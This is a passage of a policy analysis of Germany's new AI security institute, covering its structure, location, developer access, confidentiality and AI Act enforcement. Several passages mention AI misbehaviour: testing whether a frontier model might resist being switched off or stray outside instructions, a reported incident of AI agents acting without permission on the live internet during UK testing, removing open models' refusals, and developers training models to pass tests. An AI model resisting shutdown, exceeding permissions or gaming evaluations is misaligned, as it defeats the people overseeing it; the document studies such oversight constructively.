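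According to the announcement, the BSI and the BNetzA are starting by examining leading models together, above all for cyber capabilities and "increasingly" for loss of control. These are two of the four risks on Bitkom's list. The other two, mass manipulation and help with weapons of mass destruction, do not appear in Invest in Berlin's summary.

That is a sensible place to start because the BSI already works on cyberattacks, and testers can study loss of control with some of the same equipment, for example by putting an AI agent in a simulated network and watching whether it stays within its instructions. Testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen would probably require hiring biologists first. But the word "increasingly" suggests that even the work on loss of control was still at an early stage in August.

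### How the nucleus works

"Virtual" means that the institute draws on parts of two agencies and has no legal form of its own yet, so its specialists are presumably still BSI and BNetzA employees, with the same pay and superiors as before. France's institute works similarly.

Because the institute is not a legal entity, it cannot sign contracts. If a developer wants a confidentiality agreement before it shares an unreleased model, one of the agencies or a ministry would have to sign it, and the developer might then be dealing with an authority that has enforcement powers. If the institute wants to rent computing power or employ an outside expert, another body has to make the contract under its own rules and pay from its own budget.

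The BSI brings most of the relevant experience. Besides its workshops on auditing AI systems, it has produced an overview of the problems, possible measures and open tasks in making AI secure, robust and transparent. This work is a good foundation for testing whether an attacker can fool or manipulate an AI system, but a weaker one for measuring how well a model can attack a company.

The BNetzA's contribution is harder to identify. It covers safety, but it became the central authority for the AI Act only on 29 July, about a month before the launch. Its president, Klaus Müller, said then that it would ensure security and the protection of basic rights in its new role. For a market supervisor, safety is largely about whether a product on sale treats people properly. The BNetzA is still building up its AI Act supervision and may not have many people to spare for research questions such as whether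 a frontier model might resist being switched off.

The two agencies at least had reason to get to know each other before the summer. The KI-MIG, Germany's law implementing the AI Act, requires the BSI and the market surveillance authorities to cooperate. In a statement to the Bundestag in March, the BSI (2026) called its cooperation with the BNetzA the core of the planned law and indispensable for effective market surveillance. The personal contacts should also help DE-AISI, but the legal basis for this cooperation is less useful because it concerns market surveillance, which the government has expressly ruled out for the institute.

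It is unclear who leads the nucleus, since neither Invest in Berlin nor Pralle and colleagues name a director. The BMDS and the interior ministry set it up together, although Bitkom (2026) had urged the government to put one ministry clearly in charge. Suppose the BSI's testers want to send out an urgent warning about a model and their BNetzA colleagues think the evidence is too thin. Without a common superior, the two sides would have to settle the dispute themselves or take it to their ministries before the warning could go out.

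Neither Invest in Berlin nor Pralle and colleagues give figures for the nucleus's staff or computing power. A dozen specialists could follow the research and test a few models a year, but could not run anything like the British programme.

A small team can start testing without its own computers. It can use a published model over the internet and pay the developer for each use, as any company does. It can also download an open model such as Kimi K2.7 and run it on rented machines. This requires nobody's permission, and the testers can try to remove the model's trained refusals themselves, which normally requires the developer's help with a closed model. The nucleus could have practised this way from the first day and built a record to show developers. Whether it has done so is not public.

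### The second phase

The BMDS has announced a second phase in which the institute will cover more subjects and have more capacity, but it has not announced a date or fully defined the subjects. The institute will also need a legal form and a budget, which the government had not settled when it announced the start.

The modular approach lets the government start hiring before it has designed the whole institute. It could add a group for biological risks once it had found somebody good to lead it, and leave mass manipulation until later. But if ministers add subjects faster than staff, the same few people will have to cover biology and persuasion as well as hacking, and the quality of all the work will suffer.

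A provisional arrangement without an end date can also become permanent. Each agency may get used to having its own half of the institute, with its posts and money, and become reluctant to give up its best people to a new employer. A useful sign that the second phase has begun would be the first contract that names DE-AISI as the employer.

### The contest over the site

The government at first put off choosing a city, and several states and members of parliament tried to influence the decision. Saarbrücken's bid was the most elaborate of those that Pralle and colleagues describe. The city is the capital of the Saarland, a small state on the French border that is trying to become a technology hub.

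Support for the bid crossed party lines. In August the CDU group in the state parliament formally called for the institute to come to Saarbrücken, and its chair, Stephan Toscani, described the Saarland as "the ideal location". The CDU is in opposition there, but it is the chancellor's party, and it and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU, run the two ministries behind the institute. Minister-President Anke Rehlinger, a Social Democrat, offered financial help and suggested that the state might temporarily pay the institute's rent. Several local research institutions backed the bid in a letter.

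Their main argument was the number of researchers already in the city. Saarbrücken has a university, DFKI, the information security centre CISPA and two Max Planck Institutes. The BSI and the BNetzA both have branch offices there, so even the nucleus could have worked from the city. Researchers from DFKI and CISPA had also written most of the DAISI concept that CERTAIN presented, and the head of DFKI, Antonio Krüger, had called for an institute in February. Some advocates of an institute therefore stood to gain if it went to Saarbrücken.

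Bavaria campaigned for Munich, and individual members of the Bundestag spoke up for Dresden and Darmstadt. The BSI and the BNetzA both have their headquarters in Bonn, which would have made it the most convenient place for the nucleus. But being close to them is a disadvantage for a permanent institute that needs some distance from both agencies.

On 28 August a Politico newsletter reported that the institute would be based in Berlin, according to *Bundesregierung siedelt KI-Sicherheitsinstitut in Berlin an* (2026). The government confirmed it three days later. Pralle and colleagues write that the BMDS, the interior ministry and the chancellery took part in the decision and reportedly wanted the institute close to the work of the federal government.

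There is some reason to believe this explanation. Dobrindt belongs to the CSU, which governs Bavaria, so his ministry helped make a decision that went against his party's home state. But Berlin was also the politically easy choice, because the government did not have to choose among the competing states.

The decision applies only to the first phase. Saarland's economics minister said he would have preferred a single decision on the whole institute, made strictly on the merits. He announced that the state would try again in the second phase.

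### Close to the ministries or close to the researchers

Pralle and colleagues favour Berlin for the second phase as well. They expect the institute to spend much of its time on regular assessments for several ministries, urgent analyses and conversations that may involve classified material. Officials cannot discuss a secret finding over an ordinary video call and often have to meet in person or use specially protected equipment. A tester in Berlin can reach the chancellery within an hour, while the train from Saarbrücken takes about six.

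They compare this with the Federal Intelligence Service (BND), which moved its headquarters from Pullach, near Munich, to Berlin. The BND also moved because it needed to communicate quickly and coordinate closely with the government. The comparison is only partly helpful, because the BND supplies the government with intelligence every day, while a small testing institute may have something urgent to report only a few times a year.

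The BSI is a better comparison, and it weakens the case for Berlin. Its headquarters are in Bonn, yet the government made it the lead agency for AI security and relies on it during cyberattacks. Distance from Berlin is inconvenient, but a technical agency can evidently still do its work. The tests can run almost anywhere, since the computers need not be in the same city as the testers.

Pralle and colleagues also point to UK AISI, which is in London. But London has both the British ministries and the country's largest concentration of AI researchers, including those at Google DeepMind, so UK AISI's success cannot show whether closeness to the ministries or to the researchers mattered more.

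Germany does have to choose to some extent, though less than Saarbrücken's supporters suggest. Berlin has one of the country's largest clusters of AI companies and a branch of DFKI. Pralle and colleagues think recruiting may also be easier there than in the other cities. They offer no figures, but this is plausible for researchers from abroad, who may want an international city and a job for their partner. Saarbrücken's advantage is that good people already live there. But if DE-AISI hired them away from CISPA or DFKI, the research centres would lose the expertise that the government gained. Bringing specialists to Germany would do more for the country as a whole.

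The other argument for Saarbrücken is about regional policy. Germany has long spread its federal institutions across the country so that the capital does not get all the secure, well-paid jobs. Pralle and colleagues consider this aim legitimate but separate from the question of where the institute would work best. They are right, especially since the direct benefit would be small. Even an institute as large as the British one would bring only about 250 jobs to a state of around a million people. The Saarland would mainly be hoping for companies and researchers to follow.

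Free rent should not count for much in choosing a location either. It would help in the first years, but most of the institute's money will probably go on salaries and computing power. If a poor location put off even a few of the best candidates, that loss would outweigh the savings on rent.

Berlin seems the better place for an institute whose main product is advice, though by a narrower margin than Pralle and colleagues suggest. If the government wants to offer the states something in the second phase, it could put a specialised laboratory next to an existing research centre and keep the leadership in Berlin. A team testing defences against manipulated AI systems, for example, might work well beside CISPA. Splitting a very small institute would be a mistake, because the people who write the warnings need to talk to the people who ran the tests. A split would be easier if the institute had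 a few hundred employees.

While the permanent location is undecided, a researcher considering a move to Berlin with a family cannot know whether the job will later move to Saarbrücken or Munich. The longer the first phase lasts, the more likely the institute is to stay in Berlin, since employees who have settled there will resist a move. The Saarland's chances therefore depend partly on how soon the government decides.

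### The record to early December

On 3 September Wählisch wrote that the government had not yet settled many of the questions that would determine what the institute could accomplish. Published accounts show no second founding decision or permanent structure in October. When Pralle and colleagues revised their report on 16 October, they still described the legal form and the second-phase site as open. They named no director and reported no test results.

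A news search on 6 December 2026, covering the period since 5 September, found nothing newer about the institute. There may still have been job advertisements, appointments, publications or parliamentary questions that the press did not cover.

The lack of press coverage after three months is weak evidence that the nucleus is inactive. It may be reporting to ministers in confidence. Much of its early work may also be learning methods from the British and French, which seldom makes news. But several important models came out that autumn, and UK AISI published findings on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in December.

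Confidential work can help ministers, but it does little for the institute's reputation, because developers cannot judge work they have never seen. Even a short public report on an openly available model, with the method and the number of attempts, would give them something to judge. It would also show researchers in London or San Francisco what kind of work the institute does.

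## Who may learn of a finding, and who can act on it

Before letting DE-AISI test an unreleased model, a developer will want to know who else in the German state will learn the results. The government also needs to know what anyone could do about an alarming result. The government's published plans answer neither question.

### What developers gain and what they fear

Developers can benefit from an institute's competence, as Bitkom argues, because skilled outside testers may find a weakness in a model's safeguards while the company can still fix it quietly. A state institute may also know things about weapons or foreign hackers that a company cannot easily learn.

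Wählisch points out that companies can mention government tests in their model reports without disclosing what the testers found, how the company responded or whether the institute thought the response was adequate. A developer can therefore gain some credibility with customers from a test that went badly. An institute could require any public mention of its test to include a short summary in the institute's own words, but a newcomer like DE-AISI is in a poor position to insist on this.

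Developers have reason to fear theft, because anyone who copies a frontier model's files has the product. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from a British defence think tank, maps the risks of outside testing and proposes ways to manage them. A developer is safest if it keeps the model on its own computers and lets the testers send it tasks over a protected connection. But the developer may then be able to see the tests, which is a problem if they involve weaknesses in German software, and it could train its next model to pass them. If the institute runs a copy on its own machines, it can keep its tests secret, but the developer has to trust its security. Bitkom therefore considers secure computing infrastructure a precondition for access.

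Developers may also worry about delays, leaks to competitors and information reaching a regulator. Because they can refuse the next request, an institute may soften its criticism without hiding anything outright. It might write that safeguards "could be improved" when its testers got around them in an afternoon, and readers outside the institute would not know.

Keeping secret which developers give access makes it easier for others to refuse. In January 2026 a British parliamentarian noted that Google DeepMind had let UK AISI test Gemini 3 before release and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government gave no running commentary on such tests. This protects the institute's relations with developers, but it spares a company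 that refuses from having to explain why. Once models were on the market, DE-AISI could publish a list of those it had tested before release. The list would reveal no test results, but readers could see which models were missing.

### How UK AISI lost some of its early access

Even UK AISI, which has a strong reputation and no power to fine anyone, was not allowed to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic launched it for approved partners on 1 September 2026. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the *Financial Times*, adds that similar American organisations did get access. It was the first time UK AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

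The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, as saying that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth". He wants governments to make independent tests compulsory. But UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra days earlier, so Anthropic's refusal could have been an isolated decision.

Three weeks later that looked less likely. On 25 September, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the American government wanted to examine new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British did, "because they're American companies". According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

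RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a US executive order from early June that provides for a voluntary preview of certain models for the US government before any other "trusted partner" sees them. A classified threshold determines which models are covered, so a foreign institute cannot know in advance when it will have to wait.

In October the Trump administration withdrew its request to the developers, according to a *Telegraph* report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan, by then Britain's AI minister, said UK AISI would keep its pre-release access, according to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026). UK AISI evidently got at least one model afterwards, since in December it published findings on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2.

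UK AISI was purely advisory throughout these weeks, so its mandate cannot explain why it lost and regained access. The White House's attitude explains at least part of it. This is discouraging for Germany, because even a perfectly designed DE-AISI might have to wait for American approval, and the reports about the October reversal mention only Britain.

### A research institute inside two enforcement agencies

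Germany has added its own difficulty by building the nucleus from the BSI and the BNetzA, both of which can take action against companies. According to the European Commission, a market surveillance authority such as the BNetzA can get access to a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, request corrections and impose penalties.

Germany's KI-MIG, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt as *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), also requires market surveillance authorities to tell one another about observations that could matter for their work. They may exchange trade secrets when strictly necessary for their tasks under the AI Act, and they may use what they learn in their proceedings. A similar duty to share observations applies between them and the authority for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products. The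 BSI fills that role until Germany formally names an authority.

These provisions do not list DE-AISI. But the nucleus has no legal form of its own, so a BNetzA employee who tests models for it probably counts as part of the BNetzA. If a confidential test showed that a model manipulated vulnerable users, which can be a banned practice under the AI Act, the employee might have to tell the colleagues who enforce the ban. Until someone ruled out such a duty, a developer's lawyers would have to assume it existed.

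The KI-MIG offers a partial model. It creates an independent chamber inside the BNetzA to supervise certain AI systems in policing, border control and the courts. Employees answer only to the chamber's members while working for it, and the chamber takes no instructions from outside. A similar rule could make the nucleus's testers answer only to the head of DE-AISI. But the separation would need to be stricter, because the chamber's three members are the BNetzA's own president and vice-presidents.

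### From the BNetzA to the European Commission

Pralle and colleagues describe the more specific fear that if a developer voluntarily shows DE-AISI a weakness, the BNetzA might use this information to get the European Commission to act against the developer.

Under Article 88 of the AI Act, as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 88*, only the Commission may enforce the rules for providers of general-purpose models, and it entrusts this work to the AI Office. The BNetzA therefore cannot fine Anthropic or OpenAI for breaking these rules. But the article's second paragraph lets the BNetzA ask the Commission to use its powers where this is "necessary and proportionate" to help the BNetzA with its own tasks.

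For example, the BNetzA might investigate a German company's shopping assistant because it seems to manipulate vulnerable customers. If the cause appears to lie in the American model that the assistant runs on, the BNetzA can ask the Commission for help. The AI Office then has to decide whether to open an investigation.

The AI Office has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can request information, request access to a model for its own evaluation and require measures against a risk. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of global annual turnover, or 15 million euros if that is more. Refusing access for an evaluation is itself a ground for a fine, according to the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. The AI Office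 wants to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discusses risk measures with the provider, and to use its powers if these talks are not enough.

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, took effect on 27 July. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2028. It did not postpone the powers over model providers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* had pointed this out while the package was under negotiation.

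The Omnibus also made the BNetzA less of a threat to the large developers. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office is now solely responsible for AI systems that a provider builds on its own model. This includes ChatGPT, which OpenAI runs on its own models. The BNetzA still supervises most systems that other companies build on such models, but it has fewer reasons to investigate them while the high-risk rules are on hold.

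Under the European Commission's *Recital 162*, the AI Office may investigate on its own initiative, without a German request. Companies that build products on a model can complain to it, and a scientific panel of 60 experts can alert it to a risk. After an alert, the Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

A developer also has little to fear from this route before launch. The Future of Life Institute explains that the rules for model providers apply once a provider places a model on the EU market. After that, a weakness that the developer showed DE-AISI months earlier could appear in a formal request for information. Developers can reasonably fear this, but the BNetzA route adds only a little to the risk they already run by selling their models in Europe.

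### Passing on findings without names

As a remedy, Pralle and colleagues suggest that DE-AISI might give the BSI and the BNetzA only general findings that do not relate to a particular developer. It could tell them, for instance, that the newest models can take over a small company network in a few hours, but not which model did so.

A warning that leaves out the developer's name would be enough for much of the BSI's work, because a company has to protect its network in the same way no matter who made the attacker's model. But leaving out the name would seriously hinder enforcement, since the agency that could act, or could ask Brussels to act, may not know whom to act against. The name might not stay secret either. Only a few companies build frontier models, and if one of them launched a model three weeks after the warning, officials could guess which company the warning was about.

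The proposal also covers only the two German agencies. The AI Office is the body that can fine a developer over a model, and DE-AISI has already begun exchanges with it. A developer would want to know what DE-AISI tells the AI Office at least as much as what it tells German authorities.

It might be better to restrict how authorities can use a finding than to hide the developer's name. A law could let DE-AISI name the developer to the BSI when there is a serious danger, but forbid German authorities from using the information in proceedings against that developer. The KI-MIG leaves existing bans on the use of evidence untouched, so a new ban would fit. The ban should not stop an authority from discovering the same facts by itself, to keep companies from gaining immunity by confessing to DE-AISI. A German law could not bind the AI Office, which would have to give its own assurance.

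### What would happen after an alarming test

These rules would matter if, for example, an American developer gave DE-AISI two weeks with a model it planned to release the next month, and in the second week the model broke into a test copy of banking software that many German savings banks use.

The testers have learned that the software has a vulnerability and that the model is good enough to find and exploit it. The vulnerability is the easier problem, because DE-AISI can report it to the BSI without mentioning the model. The BSI can alert the software's maker, which writes an update, and the financial supervisor BaFin can press the banks to install it quickly. The remedy from Pralle and colleagues works well here. DE-AISI would only have to make sure beforehand that its confidentiality agreement with the developer did not cover flaws in other companies' software.

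The model itself is harder to deal with, since it may be able to break into other programs that nobody has tested. DE-AISI can tell the developer and the German ministries about the finding and recommend delaying the model's release, but it cannot order a delay. The BSI can prepare banks and public authorities for a new kind of attack, perhaps without saying where the warning comes from, but it has no say over when an American company releases a model.

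The BNetzA could do even less. It supervises AI systems on the German market, but the banking software is an ordinary program and the model is not yet on sale. It would also struggle to justify a request to the Commission, because none of its own tasks would require the Commission's help. BaFin takes the BNetzA's place where supervised financial firms use AI in their regulated business, but that does not apply here, because the banks are the AI's targets and not its users.

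The AI Office may already know the model exists, because a developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the Act's threshold for computing power. If DE-AISI passes on its finding, the AI Office can raise it in its talks with the developer. But before the model reaches the EU market, the Office probably cannot force the developer to change or withhold it.

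The decision therefore remains with the developer. It could improve the safeguards, postpone the launch or restrict the model to selected defenders, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. It could also decide that the German test was unrealistic and release the model on schedule. No German or European authority has a clear power to stop it at this point. The American government seems to have that power, since it forced Anthropic to switch off two models in June. The German government's quickest way to prevent the launch might be to persuade the American government to intervene.

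Once the model is on sale in the EU, the AI Office can demand access and evaluate it. If the evaluation produces a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at Union level, the Office can request measures against that risk. It can also request the model's withdrawal. These steps may take longer than an attacker needs. The developer could also argue that a danger to German savings banks is not a risk at Union level. If the developer kept the model off the European market, the AI Office might have no power over the developer, although a criminal in another country could still use the model against a German bank.

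### A fixed route from finding to action

Wählisch wants Germany to settle in advance what happens after DE-AISI discovers a serious threat. He asks which authority can demand corrective action, when the BSI, the BNetzA or the AI Office must become involved, and under what circumstances the public should learn of the danger. He warns that without a formal route from findings to action, DE-AISI could do impressive research that has no effect.

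A fixed route would save time, because officials would not have to work out during an emergency who may call whom, but it would not give anyone the missing power over an unreleased model. In the banking case, the rule might require DE-AISI to inform the developer and the BSI on the same day, and the ministries to decide within three days whether to name the developer to the AI Office. The public would learn of the software flaw once an update was available, since an earlier announcement would mainly help attackers.

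An unclear duty to involve regulators would probably deter developers more than a clear one, because they would have to allow for every possible disclosure. If DE-AISI published the rules and wrote them into its access agreements, a developer would know before the test which results could leave the institute. The agreement could also require the developer to answer a serious finding in writing before the launch, which would create a contractual obligation where the law provides none. The institute could later publish the answer.

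The National Security Council could adopt the route, since both ministers responsible for DE-AISI sit on it. Although the council usually works in secret, it would have to let developers read the rules, or the rules would not reassure them.

The government also needs a procedure for harm that the institute itself causes. In July 2026, AI agents acted without permission on the live internet during testing by UK AISI. After this incident, Wählisch wants German tests to have strict limits on what agents can reach, continuous monitoring and an independent review of serious incidents.

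It is not clear who would carry out such a review in Germany. The BSI would normally investigate a cyber incident, but it supplies part of the nucleus and might have to investigate its own employees. The two ministries that set up the institute would have an interest in a mild report. Germany has solved a similar problem in aviation by having a bureau separate from the airline supervisor investigate accidents. DE-AISI is too small to need a permanent bureau, but the government could appoint a few outside experts now, including someone from a foreign institute, and give them the right to see the test logs and publish their conclusions.

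### Partners abroad and the AI Office

Cooperation with other institutes could give DE-AISI some of the knowledge it cannot yet get from developers. In April 2026 the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the UK wanted to work on AI security with "middle powers" such as Germany, France and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos had made other governments curious about the institute's methods.

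Britain and Germany later set out their cooperation in a joint statement, which the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce reproduces as *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*. They intend to share best practice on testing, including what advanced AI means for cybersecurity, and to align their research priorities. UK AISI will work with DE-AISI and the two German ministries, and the countries want their teams to exchange knowledge through "novel collaboration".

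This is valuable for a new institute, which could learn in a few months how to build a simulated network or score a test. But the two governments do not promise to share results on particular models or to test unreleased models together. UK AISI may not be free to do either if a developer has given it access in confidence. In the banking case, Germany could have learned the method from the British and still had to find the flaw itself.

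The agreement with France is similar but shorter. At its meeting on 17 July 2026, the Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026) announced that INESIA, the French institute, would collaborate with "its German counterpart", which had not yet formally started work. France and Germany, too, want to share best practice and expertise. France may be the more useful partner on questions about the AI Act, since its institute also has to work alongside the AI Office, whereas Britain can teach more about testing frontier models.

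The same meeting separately covered plans for a European frontier AI initiative, for which France and Germany want to provide computing power, talent and investment. If the initiative eventually produces a competitive model, DE-AISI would have at least one frontier developer that does not have to consider the US government's wishes. That is a distant prospect, and it would create a different problem, because the German government would be testing a product it had helped pay for.

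The international network of institutes is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. DSIT, the British department responsible for UK AISI, used this name when it announced a partnership with Australia. The new name fits a group that compares test methods better than one that agrees on rules. Pralle and colleagues conclude from the joint statements that DE-AISI is meant to join the network, but do not report that it has. Membership would help DE-AISI check whether its tests give the same results as other countries' tests, but would not give it a right to access unreleased models.

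The exchange with the AI Office is more delicate because the Office's competences under EU law cover much of what DE-AISI is supposed to study. In the British-German statement, Digital Minister Wildberger took care to say that the cooperation respects those competences. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must address all four risks that Bitkom wants DE-AISI to concentrate on, so the choice of subjects alone cannot justify a separate German institute.

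One argument for the German institute is that the EU's AI Office may not have enough people. Lawfare cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. UK AISI is already much larger. But this only supports having more testers, and Germany could have lent some to the AI Office instead.

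National security is a better reason, since the member states are still responsible for it. The AI Office checks whether a provider follows European rules, but the German government needs to know whether a model endangers a particular waterworks, payment system or military network, even if the provider has broken no rule. To find out, testers may need classified information about weak points in these systems, which Germany would be reluctant to share with Brussels, let alone with a developer in California. They could not safely run such tests on a developer's own computers, so DE-AISI would need either an openly available model or a developer willing to let it run a copy on German machines.
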